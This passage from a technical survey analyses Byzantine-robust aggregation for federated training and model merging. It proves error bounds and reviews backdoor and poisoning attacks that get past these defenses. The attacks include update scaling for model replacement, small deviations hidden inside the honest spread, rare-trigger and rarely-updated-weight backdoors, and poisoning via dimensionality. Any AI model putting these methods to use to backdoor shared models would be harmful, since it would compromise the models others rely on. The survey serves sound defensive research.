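Allouah and colleagues, in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced this definition with a simpler one that makes no assumption about randomness. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − f contributors,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the group)

where x̄ is the group's average update. The bound has to hold for every group of that size because the server doesn't know which group is the honest one. In words, the squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. A smaller κ is better.

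In the earlier example, the honest values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 have an average of 1.05 and a variance of 0.0125. If an attacker adds a value of 10, the median is 1.1. Its squared distance from the honest average is 0.0025, or 0.2 times the variance. The plain average is 2.84, and its squared distance is 256 times the variance. The attacker could raise that ratio without limit, so no κ exists for the plain average.

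No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose eight of ten contributors send 0 and two send 1, and the server has to tolerate two malicious contributors. There are at least two possible worlds:

- The two who sent 1 are malicious. All the honest values are 0, so their variance is 0 and the rule has to return exactly 0.
- Two of those who sent 0 are malicious. The honest contributors sent six 0s and two 1s, with an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875.

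The server receives the same ten numbers in both worlds, so it returns 0 in both. In the second world, this gives an error of 0.25, and its square is a third of the honest inputs' variance, 0.1875. So κ is at least 1/3, which equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 10 and f = 2.

The table gives the values of κ proved for the main rules, where r = f/(n − 2f). The columns headed "with mixing" give the values when nearest-neighbor mixing comes before the rule. Allouah and colleagues proved that if a rule's value is κ without mixing, its value with mixing is at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

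| Rule | Proved κ | 2 of 10 malicious | With mixing | 2 of 100 malicious | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 2.67 | 7.33 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.11 | 16.2 | 4.17 | 0.84 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 8.00 | 18.0 | 6.13 | 1.16 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging n − f updates | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))² / (n − 2f) | 4.43 | 10.9 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
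| Centered clipping, ideal radius | 4δ / (1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))), with δ = f/n | 4.00 | 10.0 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Best possible | r | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When malicious contributors are rare, κ is small for the trimmed mean but not for the medians or Krum. As in the bucketing example, the medians and Krum return the more common value when every contributor sends either −1 or +1. If the honest contributors are evenly split, their average is 0 and their variance is 1, but a single attacker who sends +1 makes these rules return +1. Their κ is therefore at least 1, however small the attacker's share. With the same inputs, the trimmed mean returns 0.11 for ten honest contributors and almost 0 for 1,000.

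Mixing solves this problem when attackers are rare. With two attackers among 100, it lowers the proved κ for Krum from 6.13 to 1.16, but with two among ten, it makes the proved values worse. Wang and colleagues note that mixing improves the guarantee only if the malicious share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth.

These are worst-case bounds, and in practice mixing can help well beyond that limit. Allouah and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with 17 contributors, four of them malicious, and very unevenly divided data. Under the most damaging of five attacks, mixing raised Krum's accuracy from 10% to 70% and the trimmed mean's from 27% to 79%. Plain averaging reached 98% when there were no attackers.

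Bucketing has a weaker guarantee because it reduces the variance only on average over the random shuffles. An unlucky shuffle can put similar updates in the same bucket and leave the variance unchanged, and an attacker can do the most damage in such a round.

The figures for Krum and Multi-Krum apply to slightly modified versions that compare each update with one more neighbor than the originals do. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) introduced this change, which raises the limit on malicious contributors from (n − 2)/2 to n/2.

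The true κ may be well below the proved value. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define the optimal coefficient κ* as the smallest κ for which the bound always holds. They lower Krum's factor from 6 to (√2 + 1)², about 5.83. With two attackers among ten, Krum's κ* lies between 1 and 7.8.

Bareilles and colleagues also proved the bound for Multi-Krum, which practitioners had long preferred to Krum without a proof of this kind. The 2022 paper had proved a weaker guarantee, which depends on the largest distance between any two honest updates. With two attackers among ten, κ* for Multi-Krum is between 1.33 and 4.43. This is consistent with practitioners' experience that Multi-Krum works better than Krum, but the bounds don't prove it for this case because the two rules' ranges overlap.

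### From one round to a finished model

Training with a robust rule aims to minimize the honest objective, which is the average loss over the honest contributors' data. From here on, g is the gradient of that average. The contributors' own gradients differ from g because their data differ, and the usual assumption is that their variance is at most G² at every possible setting of the weights. If contributors use all their data in every round, there is no random error, and the argument has four steps:

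1. By the definition of κ, the squared distance between the rule's output R and g is at most κG².
2. The server changes the weights by −R/L, where L is a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. It follows that the new loss is at most the old loss − (‖g‖² − ‖R − g‖²) / 2L.
3. The honest loss therefore falls in every round in which ‖g‖² is greater than κG².
4. The loss has a lowest possible value, so it can't keep falling. Sooner or later, ‖g‖² has to come down to about κG².

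Allouah and colleagues proved a version of this for the model that had the smallest combined update in T rounds:

‖g‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L × (starting loss − lowest possible loss) / T

Suppose G² is 0.3 and the server uses the trimmed mean with two attackers among ten. The first term is then 4 × 2.67 × 0.3 = 3.2. If the second term is 1 after 1,000 rounds, it is 0.01 after 100,000. The bound falls from 4.2 to 3.21, and more rounds cannot bring it below 3.2.

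A small gradient means no small change to the weights would improve the model much. A neural network with a small gradient isn't necessarily the best possible model, but training without attackers has the same limitation.

In practice, contributors use random samples, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved a bound that includes the random error. For a robust rule combined with worker momentum, the average of ‖g‖² over T rounds is at most a constant times

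cδζ² + σ√(F(cδ + 1/n) / T) + F/T

Here δ is the malicious share of contributors, ζ² bounds the heterogeneity as G² does above, σ is the size of the random error, c depends on the rule, and F depends on the starting loss. The last two terms shrink as training goes on. The first doesn't, because averaging over rounds removes chance differences between samples but not lasting differences between contributors, such as a hospital's unusual mix of patients.

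No rule can remove this leftover error entirely. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every algorithm has an error of at least a constant times δζ² on some set of contributors, however long it runs. The ten contributors above show why. Suppose each contributor's number is now the value of a single weight that best fits their data, and their loss is half the squared distance from that value. With the same ten numbers, the best weight for the honest contributors is 0 if the two who prefer 1 are malicious, but 0.25 if two of those who prefer 0 are malicious.

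Malicious contributors can behave throughout as if their data led to the value they claim, so the server receives the same input as it would if they were honest. Any weight it chooses is wrong by at least 0.125 in one of these two cases. More rounds don't help because they don't reveal who is honest.

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, separated the two kinds of error and found the limits for both. Their Byzantine error never goes away, and their optimization error ε shrinks with more computation. The Byzantine error in the length of the gradient is at least a constant times √(ρδ) × ζ, where ρ measures the quality of the rule. The number of gradient calculations needed to reach a given ε is at least a constant times

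Fρδσ²/ε⁴ + Fσ²/((1 − δ)nε⁴) + F/ε²

Attackers therefore make training slower as well as less accurate. Adding contributors reduces the second term, but the first remains as long as the malicious share stays the same. Halving ε makes both terms 16 times larger. Shi and colleagues also designed methods that reach these limits, up to logarithmic factors, for neural networks and other non-convex problems, so better algorithms can improve little on them under the same assumptions.

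The leftover error can disappear if the model is large enough to fit every honest contributor's data at once. All the honest gradients then approach zero together, so a malicious update stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach an exact solution in this case if the malicious share is small enough, and they consider the assumption realistic for large networks. It is less convincing when contributors want different answers to the same question, as they may when fine-tuning a chatbot, because no single model can satisfy all of them.

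### Why the breakdown point falls below one half

The assumption that G² limits disagreement everywhere fails even in simple problems. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with one weight θ and two honest contributors whose gradients are θ and 0. Their average is θ/2 and their variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ moves away from zero. The paper therefore lets the disagreement grow with the gradient:

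variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

In the example, G is 0 and B is 1. Under this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee anything unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

The breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²), which equals one half only if B is 0. In step 1 of the four-step argument, the squared error can now be as large as κ(G² + B²‖g‖²). If κB² is 1 or more, the error can be as large as the gradient, however far the model is from a good solution, so the loss may never fall. With the best possible κ, which is f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

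The proof that no algorithm can do better again compares two worlds. Suppose f contributors have data that strongly favor a distant weight z, and another f have data that strongly favor 0. The remaining n − 2f also do best at 0, but their loss is almost flat. In one world, the contributors who favor z are honest and those who strongly favor 0 are malicious. In the other, the roles are reversed.

The middle group is honest in both worlds and may be the majority, but it has little influence on which weight is best. The other two groups are equal, so the server has no basis for choosing between them. A larger B allows the middle group's losses to be flatter. Once f/n reaches the breakdown point, z can be as far away as the attacker likes.

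Below the breakdown point, the unavoidable error still grows with B. For neural networks, the lower bound on ‖g‖² is

¼ × f / (n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

The table shows its effect with two attackers among ten.

| B² | Breakdown point | f / (n − (2 + B²)f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 |
| 2.5 | 22% | 2 |
| 3 | 20% | No guarantee possible |

Guarantees for actual rules stop at a smaller B², because their proved κ is larger than the best possible one. With two attackers among ten, the trimmed mean has a proved κ of 2.67, so B² has to be below 0.375 instead of 3. As B² approaches that limit, the guaranteed rate of progress also falls, because the bound divides it by a factor that grows as 1/(1 − κB²). Allouah and colleagues left open whether attackers can always cause this slowdown.

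The experiments agree with the general picture. When each contributor had images of only one digit, four rules combined with mixing all failed once more than a quarter of the contributors were malicious.

Heterogeneity can make the guarantee empty when finished models are merged. A merge is a single round, so only the bound on distance applies. In a merge of three models, one of them malicious, the best possible κ is 1/(3 − 2) = 1. Zhang and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles. If the two honest task vectors are exactly at right angles and have length 1, their average has length 0.71 and lies 0.71 from each of them. Even the best possible rule may then be wrong by 0.71, the full length of the honest average. A rule that ignored all three contributions and returned the base model would also satisfy this bound.

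### What the guarantee is about

These training results all concern the honest objective. If honest contributors' data never contain the trigger, a backdoored model has the same honest loss as a clean model that differs from it only on triggered inputs, so even a proof that training reached the exact minimum would not rule out a backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues state that their focus is "on the overall accuracy of the trained model, not on any subproblem", and call targeted backdoors an open problem.

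The bound on distance is more relevant, since a backdoor is a change to the weights. Suppose a simple model had a separate weight for each word, and the trigger "MG" never occurred in honest data. Every honest update to the weight for "MG" would be 0. If attackers were a minority, the coordinate-wise median would also be 0, so they could not plant the backdoor.

A language model offers much less protection of this kind because most of its weights affect many different inputs. The more the honest updates to those weights differ, the further attackers can move the result. With two attackers among ten, the proved bound for the trimmed mean allows a shift of up to √2.67 = 1.63 times the typical distance between an honest update and the honest average. The bound limits only the length of the shift, so attackers may be able to choose a direction that barely changes the honest loss but greatly changes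 the model's behavior on triggered inputs.

The theorems also assume an honest server that can read every update. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) shows how participants can do without one. Small committees jointly compute an approximate coordinate-wise median from encrypted pieces of the updates, with random noise added for privacy. The researchers tested the system with up to a million participants. Fewer than a quarter of participants may be malicious, a limit set by the cryptography and the way the committees form. *GISKARD* also uses (f, κ)-robustness as its standard, so its guarantee concerns the same property as the theorems that assume a server.

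### The safety argument as four premises

The theorems show that the result of a round is close to the honest average if the first two premises below hold. Concluding that the shared model is safe requires all four.

1. Byzantine contributors are a bounded minority. Their share has to stay below the breakdown point, and for most rules the server also needs an upper limit on their number. Wang and colleagues showed for two rules that assuming too many attackers only weakens the guarantee, while assuming too few can make training fail.
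2. Honest contributions resemble one another. The permitted error is proportional to their variance, and strong heterogeneity also lowers the share of attackers that any rule can handle.
3. What the rule examines is what changes the model. The theorems apply to the vectors that the server compares and combines. They don't automatically apply if it combines the two matrices of a LoRA adapter separately, when the model changes by their product, or if participants exchange written answers and calculate the updates themselves.
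4. An aggregate close to the honest average is safe. None of the theorems above supports this premise, because they measure distance between weights and loss on honest data, and a backdoor may need only a small change in the weights and have no effect on that loss.

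## Is an update close to the honest average a safe one?

The theorems limit the distance between the combined update and the honest average. In a model with many weights, even a short distance can allow a large change in behavior, because distance adds up over the weights. An error of 0.01 in each of a million weights gives a distance of √(1,000,000 × 0.01²) = 10. The median or the trimmed mean would discard a single error of 10 in one weight, which is the same distance, but a million errors of 0.01 look like ordinary variation.

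The effect of those small errors depends on their signs. Suppose a simple model scores an input by multiplying each of its million entries, all +1 or −1, by a weight and adding up the products. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the score moves by about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An attacker can instead give each error the same sign as the matching entry of one chosen input. The errors then add up, and that input's score moves by 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Other inputs have unrelated signs, so their scores move by only about 10. A test on ordinary inputs would give much the same result for both sets of errors.

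*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for neural networks. If tiny changes to an input can fool the original network, then one layer's weights can be changed to produce the attacker's answer on the backdoor examples while leaving the layer's output on every ordinary example exactly as it was. The proof puts an upper limit on the size of this change, but it requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples. Real training sets have far more examples than a layer has units, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for describing a working model.

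The guarantees also depend on the number of weights. Karimireddy and colleagues proved an error bound for the coordinate-wise median with bucketing that grows in proportion to the number of weights. They suspected that this factor came from their way of measuring, and the later bound by Allouah and colleagues doesn't have it. But in all these bounds, the variance among honest updates is a sum over the weights, so if the variation per weight stays the same, a model with 100 times as many weights allows a shift ten times as long.

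### Hiding inside the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that makes small changes to many weights. For each weight, the attackers estimate the average and standard deviation of the honest values. They can do this from their own machines' honest results if everyone's data are alike. They then all send the same value, slightly off the average.

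How far attackers can stray from the honest average depends on how many honest contributors happen to lie further out. With 24 attackers among 50 contributors, two such honest contributors are enough to make the attackers' value the median. Baruch and colleagues put the limit at 1.75 standard deviations. Counting only the 26 honest contributors gives about 1.4, which is still a large shift when repeated in the same direction every round.

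The backdoor version needed a much smaller deviation from the honest average. Twelve of the 51 contributors were malicious, and the model used about a million weights to sort the small pictures of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The trigger was a bright square in the corner of the picture. The attackers trained a backdoored model with a penalty for straying from the honest average, then limited every entry to within 0.2 standard deviations of that average.

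| Rule | Accuracy on normal pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 59.6% | – |
| Averaging | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |

The trimmed mean here is the variant used inside Bulyan. On handwritten digits, the backdoor worked at least 99.9% of the time under all three robust rules, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Some of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 may come from the rules themselves, since the only baseline without an attack uses plain averaging.

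This experiment is the clearest evidence against the fourth premise. If every weight varies equally, an honest update with a million weights typically lies √1,000,000 = 1,000 standard deviations from the honest average. The malicious update lies at most 200 away if the attackers estimate the average well. Because it is closer to the average than the honest updates are, Krum is likely to select it.

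Even a rule that meets the strictest guarantee (f, κ)-robustness allows could let the backdoor in. For 12 attackers among 51, the smallest possible κ is 12/27 = 0.44, which permits a shift of √0.44 = 0.67 times the typical honest distance. The attackers used a shift of at most about 0.2 times that distance.

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the push. The twelve attackers moved the average by at most 0.24 × 0.2 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations, whereas the robust rules discarded much of the honest variation and kept the attackers' values. This is no reason to prefer averaging, though, because when Baruch and colleagues allowed a larger push on the digits, the backdoor worked on 100% of pictures containing the trigger under averaging too.

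The same method can also greatly reduce a model's overall accuracy. With 20% of contributors malicious and their updates shifted by one standard deviation, the CIFAR-10 model lost 28% of its accuracy under averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. Under Krum, it lost a third of its accuracy with only 5% malicious. Worker momentum reduces the variation among honest updates that such attacks exploit, but its guarantees concern overall accuracy, as the last section explained.

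### A short distance in the wrong direction

An update can also be close to the honest average and point the opposite way. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example with honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which is only 0.2 from the honest average but moves the weight in the wrong direction.

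Krum fails in a different way. Suppose six honest values are 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Each attacker's four nearest neighbors are the other two attackers, at distance zero, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, which gives it a score of 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum picks −0.1, although the honest average is 0.22.

In one set of experiments, 25 contributors trained a network on CIFAR-10, and the attackers sent the honest average multiplied by a negative number. Twelve attackers stopped the network from learning when updates were combined with the median, and eleven did so with Krum. The median was more vulnerable to large multiples and Krum to small ones. Krum withstood a multiple of −10, which is close to the attack its designers tested, but failed at −1, −0.5 and −0.1.

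Those are the largest numbers of attackers that the two rules are supposed to handle, and the theorems guarantee very little at those numbers. For 12 attackers among 25 contributors, the proved κ for the median is 4 × 13² = 676, and even the best possible value is 12. Xie and colleagues don't dispute the theorems but argue that a bound on distance is the wrong target, because the true gradient shrinks during training while the random error doesn't. With 13 honest contributors, attackers can reverse the median's average direction once the gradient in each weight is below 0.29 times the random error.

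Fang and colleagues got similar results with 20 attackers among 100. In each round, their attackers estimate which way every weight would move without them, then push the combined model the other way as far as the rule allows. On handwritten digits, a version in which the attackers see only their own machines raised the error rate from 11% to 75% under Krum, from 6% to 28% under the median and from 6% to 14% under the trimmed mean. On a set of tissue images, the error rate under the trimmed mean rose from 17% to 69%.

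The attack began to work when 10% to 15% of contributors were malicious, and it grew stronger as honest data became more varied. Random noise and wrong labels, which many earlier tests used as attacks, did much less damage. Training error fell throughout, so a check for sudden jumps in it would have missed the attack. The server's operator would still have noticed eventually, because the finished model was visibly bad.

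### Behaviors that honest data never touch

A backdoor leaves no such evidence and takes far fewer attackers to plant. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained a next-word predictor with 10 million weights on the posts of about 83,000 Reddit users. The server picked 100 users per round and averaged their updates. The attacker wanted the model to finish a particular sentence with a word the attacker had chosen.

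The attacker trained a backdoored model close to the current one and multiplied the difference by 100 to cancel the dilution from averaging. The researchers call this model replacement because the resulting average is roughly the attacker's model. One participant in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, after which it slowly faded. Eight participants controlled by the attacker, out of 80,000, kept the success rate at an average of 50%. Attackers who only poisoned their data needed at least 50 times as many participants.

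The backdoor persisted in large part because of how this model stored words. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, made up 94% of the weights, and each participant changed only the embeddings for words in their own posts. When the trigger was rare, the weights for it kept the values the attacker had set.

The attacker also needed a shorter update when the trigger was rarer. Making the model continue a sentence ending in "is" with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3. When the trigger ended in "tastes", which is about 800 times rarer than "is", an update of length 26.7 was enough.

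Krum made the attack easier. The attacker only had to submit a backdoored model close to the current one, without amplifying it, and controlling a tiny fraction of the 1,000 participants gave a high chance that Krum would select that model. A coordinate-wise median protects against model replacement, but here it lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack.

*Attack of the Tails* takes the idea of rarity further by targeting inputs that the model would normally get right but that hardly occur in anyone's data. Its attackers taught an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a tweet classifier to label praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. In the main tests, each round had ten contributors and one attacker took part every ten rounds, so 1% of all updates came from an attacker.

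Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues tested five defenses: clipping long updates, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and adding a little random noise. Attackers who controlled their own training kept their model within a fixed distance of the current shared model, and with careful tuning they got past all five. Attackers who could only poison their data got past clipping and the geometric median, but Krum blocked them on both the pictures and the tweets, and Multi-Krum did so only on the pictures.

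Honest contributors can erase this kind of backdoor if their data include the rare inputs with correct labels. The attack weakened as honest contributors held more of these examples, but it was still fairly strong when they held half. But the rules that reject unusual updates also reject the helpful updates trained on these examples. When ten honest contributors had correctly labeled Southwest planes, Krum, one such rule, never selected any of their updates.

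Later attackers exploited weights that honest contributors barely change, as well as rare inputs. *SoK*, a survey of poisoning in federated learning (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes an attack called Neurotoxin that changes only these weights, so that honest contributors' training won't overwrite the backdoor. The coordinate-wise median should work well against this attack, because the honest values for those weights lie close together. Rules that measure the distance between whole updates lack this advantage.

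The table lists the share of attackers at which each rule failed.

| Attack | Malicious share | Rules that failed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 0.01% of participants for averaging, a tiny fraction for Krum | Averaging, Krum | Backdoor |
| Baruch and colleagues | 24% for the backdoor, 20% for lost accuracy | Trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan | Both |
| Xie and colleagues | 48% for the median, 44% for Krum | Median, Krum | Lost accuracy |
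| Fang and colleagues | 20% | Krum, trimmed mean, median | Lost accuracy |
| Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues | About 1% of updates | Clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, geometric median, weak noise | Backdoor |

### The poison of dimensionality

In two very simple kinds of model, attackers can do more than add a backdoor. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studied linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features, and logistic regression, which turns such a sum into the probability of a yes. The server calculates a gradient for each training example and combines the gradients with either the geometric median or a clipped mean, which shortens long gradients before averaging.

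Let D be the number of weights, H the number of honest examples and P the number of poisoned ones. The theorem applies if

D ≥ 169 × (H/P)²

For any model the attacker picks, some set of P poisoned examples then almost certainly makes that model a stationary point, where the combined gradient is zero and training stops. With one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, the condition holds for models with at least 1.69 million weights.

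The proof relies on random directions in a space with many dimensions being nearly at right angles, so only about 1/√D of the length of an honest example's gradient helps to correct the model. Together, the H honest examples pull with a strength of at most about 13H/√D. The attacker sends P examples that the target model already fits perfectly, so their gradients at that model are zero. The geometric median then stays at zero unless the honest pull is stronger than P. Setting P ≥ 13H/√D and squaring gives the condition above.

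The poisoned examples don't have to look strange. For linear regression, the attacker can draw the features from the same distribution as everyone else and label them as the target model would.

The main version of the theorem requires far more honest training examples than weights, with H at least 6,272 × D × ln D. For 1.69 million weights, that is about 150 billion honest examples. Hoang gives a second version for smaller datasets, which needs at least 728 × √(H ln D) poisoned examples.

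That second version hardly applies to fine-tuning either. The 10-megabyte adapter for Llama-2-7B has about five million weights if each takes two bytes. With that many weights, the required number of poisoned examples exceeds H until there are about eight million honest examples. Fine-tuning sets are usually much smaller.

Other assumptions fit language models badly as well:

- The honest features have to be spread evenly in all directions, which is hardly true of text.
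- The rule has to combine individual examples. A contributor's update averages many examples and so points in a better direction. Hoang conjectures that with N examples per contributor, the threshold for D rises about N-fold.
- The model has to be linear. For neural networks Hoang offers only an informal argument and expects the threshold to be higher.
- A stationary point is a place where training would stop. The theorem doesn't show that training would get there from a given start, such as a good base model.

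Hoang's experiments suggest that the danger extends to the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which the proof doesn't cover. In a linear regression with 5,000 honest examples, two poisoned ones did serious damage under the trimmed mean. On pictures of digits and clothes, with at most 1% poison, the error first fell as the model grew and then rose again.

Training fewer weights, as LoRA does, is therefore a defense in itself. If the formula applied to language models, attackers would need about 0.016% as many poisoned examples as honest ones to control all seven billion weights of a model, but 0.6% to control an adapter with five million weights. These figures are only a rough indication, because Hoang leaves open whether it does.

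### Are the attacks realistic?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the literature exaggerates the threat. They point out that for Gboard, Google's keyboard app, 25% malicious contributors would mean 250 million phones. They tested attacks on accuracy with much smaller shares. Under plain averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of contributors poisoned their data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% manipulated their updates directly. With robust aggregation rules, even 1% malicious contributors usually lowered accuracy by less than one point. Norm bounding, which shortens any update above a fixed length, protected as well as the more elaborate rules.

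This argument is good for phones but much weaker for open models. In a run with ten contributors, like those of Zhao and colleagues, a single attacker makes up 10% of the contributors. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider small federations safe because banks and hospitals sign contracts and have professionals maintain their software. Volunteers on the internet do neither, and an attacker may be able to register several times.

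The study also deliberately excludes backdoors. Its reassuring result at 1% concerns accuracy, but *Attack of the Tails* planted backdoors at about the same share despite clipping, which works the same way as norm bounding. Model replacement is harder to carry out because the attacker must control its update, wait until the model has nearly finished learning, and know roughly how many others take part. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it highly effective but less realistic for similar reasons, and adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade over later rounds.

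Tests of defenses have also been unrealistic, in ways that make the defenses look stronger than they are. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defenses for federated learning. Around 30% used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are hard to damage even without a defense, and 40% used simplistic attacks. The researchers re-evaluated three defenses and found that these flaws had led to wrong conclusions about robustness.

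Researchers often test defenses against lost accuracy separately from defenses against backdoors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, FLPoison, that runs 15 attacks and 17 defenses of both kinds in the same settings and with varying heterogeneity. According to them, Krum, Multi-Krum and both kinds of median cope well with crude attacks such as random noise and reversed updates. Attacks that imitate the statistics of honest updates, including those by Baruch and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, are harder to detect.

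Newer work still treats attacks on accuracy separately from backdoors. In 2026, Shome and Eiers tested their compression-based rule only against attacks on accuracy, with contributors who had similar data, so its good results don't show whether it stops backdoors.

### Filters that look for a direction

If attackers all push the same way, a server could search for that direction instead of measuring distances. Spectral filters do this by finding the direction in which the updates vary most and removing the contributors farthest along it. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor experiment, the attackers' updates could be up to 200 standard deviations out along their common direction, where honest updates vary by about one.

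It is hard to find that direction among a million. Each honest update has a random error about 1,000 standard deviations long, in a different direction from the others. With only 51 updates, one such error creates more variance along its own direction than the twelve attackers create along theirs, so a filter based only on the greatest variance would start by removing honest contributors. Having many more contributors would solve this, but few projects have that many.

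The spectral methods with proofs for heterogeneous data also require a lot of computation. Karimireddy and colleagues note that they take at least about d² operations, where d is the number of weights. That is 25 trillion operations per round for an adapter with five million weights, and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a full model with seven billion.

Filters that need less computation give up some of the guarantees. Divide-and-Conquer also searches for suspicious directions, but its computation grows only in proportion to d. In the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, it reached 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack, against 86.6% for averaging. In the same comparison, some older rules lost more accuracy when contributors' data differed, with Krum reaching 46.9% and Bulyan 81.1%.

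*FedSurrogate* (2026) reduces the dimension by comparing only the layers where the backdoor is expected to concentrate. When it flags a contributor, it replaces those layers with those of the most similar trusted contributor and keeps the rest. This preserves more honest knowledge than discarding the whole update. But the method depends on finding the right layers, and an attacker who knows the method has a reason to put the backdoor in others.

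### Clipping and noise

After clipping the updates, a server can add random noise to the result to mask an attacker's remaining influence. This combination comes from differential privacy, a method for hiding whether a particular person's data was used in training. The combination also makes simple model replacement much harder, because an attacker can no longer gain influence by multiplying an update by 100.

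Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping with added noise on their word predictor, with 1,000 participants in a round. When 50 of them were malicious, the attack still worked for five of the ten trigger sentences. For the other five, the backdoor needed a longer update than the clipping limit of 15 allowed. Tighter clipping and stronger noise stopped the attack for all ten, but greatly reduced the word predictor's accuracy.

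The experiments with rare inputs found the same trade-off. Enough noise removed the Southwest backdoor, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, and lowered accuracy on the Southwest planes even more. Noise hides any small change to the model, whether that change is a backdoor or knowledge of an uncommon kind of input.

These two studies come closest to testing the rules on language models, but the language models they used were small recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. On the tweets, Krum kept the backdoor out when the attackers could only poison data, but none of the five defenses kept it out when the attackers controlled their updates. A LoRA adapter normally doesn't change the word embeddings, so rare triggers would lose the protection they had in the word predictor. The backdoor would have to share weights with everything the honest contributors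 teach the model, and might fade sooner. But a modern language model has far more capacity to learn something extra.

### Certified defenses

A certified defense proves that the model's answer to a given input would stay the same no matter what a limited number of malicious contributors had sent. The guarantee applies to individual answers rather than to the distance between weights.

One way to get such a guarantee is to train several models and let them vote. Suppose 100 contributors form 20 separate groups of five, and each group trains its own model. Three attackers can corrupt at most three of the models. If 14 models choose one answer and six choose another, the first answer would still win 11 to 9 after three votes changed. This is true whether or not the attackers used a backdoor, however small their changes were and whichever trigger they chose, so this kind of certificate does not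 need the fourth premise.

Certified defenses can greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 contributors, Shejwalkar and colleagues list an accuracy of 74.2% for an ensemble method and 64.1% for CRFL, another certified defense, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. The ensemble method also requires contributors to have memory for many models instead of one. Its certificate covers only inputs on which the vote is clear enough, and a certified answer can still be wrong because the certificate guarantees only that the models would have given the same answer without the attackers.

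For language models, LoRA would remove much of the memory problem, since one copy of Llama-2-7B with twenty adapters takes up 14.2 gigabytes, compared with 280 for twenty full copies. Voting is a harder problem, because twenty models can easily vote on whether a message is spam but will rarely write the same paragraph. They could vote on each word in turn, but the attackers would then need to win only one close vote to change the rest of the text.

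## What happens without a large, similar honest majority

The robust rules work only if honest contributors outnumber the attackers and send similar updates. Someone merging models at home usually meets neither condition, because they combine only two or three models and choose each one for something the others can't do.

### Merging two or three models

With two models and one attacker, no rule can identify the bad model by comparing weights. If the task vectors are a and b, the right result is a when the attacker sent b, and b when the attacker sent a. The aggregator receives the same two vectors in both cases, so it has to return the same result. The guarantee that Allouah and colleagues proved for the geometric median doesn't apply, because it requires fewer than half of the contributors to be attackers, and here exactly half are. A user who trained one of the models knows which one to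 trust, but only because they trained it.

Three models with one attacker do meet the condition, but now the difficulty is that the models differ. Suppose three task vectors, (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), each carry one skill and change a weight that the other two don't change. This is only a slight exaggeration, since task vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles. Suppose the third vector also carries a backdoor.

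| Rule | Result | What the merged model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1, 1, 1) | A third of every change, including the backdoor |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0, 0, 0) | Nothing, so it is the base model |
| Trimmed mean, removing one value from each end | (0, 0, 0) | Nothing |
| Krum | One of the three vectors | One whole model, possibly the attacker's |
| Geometric median | (1, 1, 1) | A third of every change, including the backdoor |

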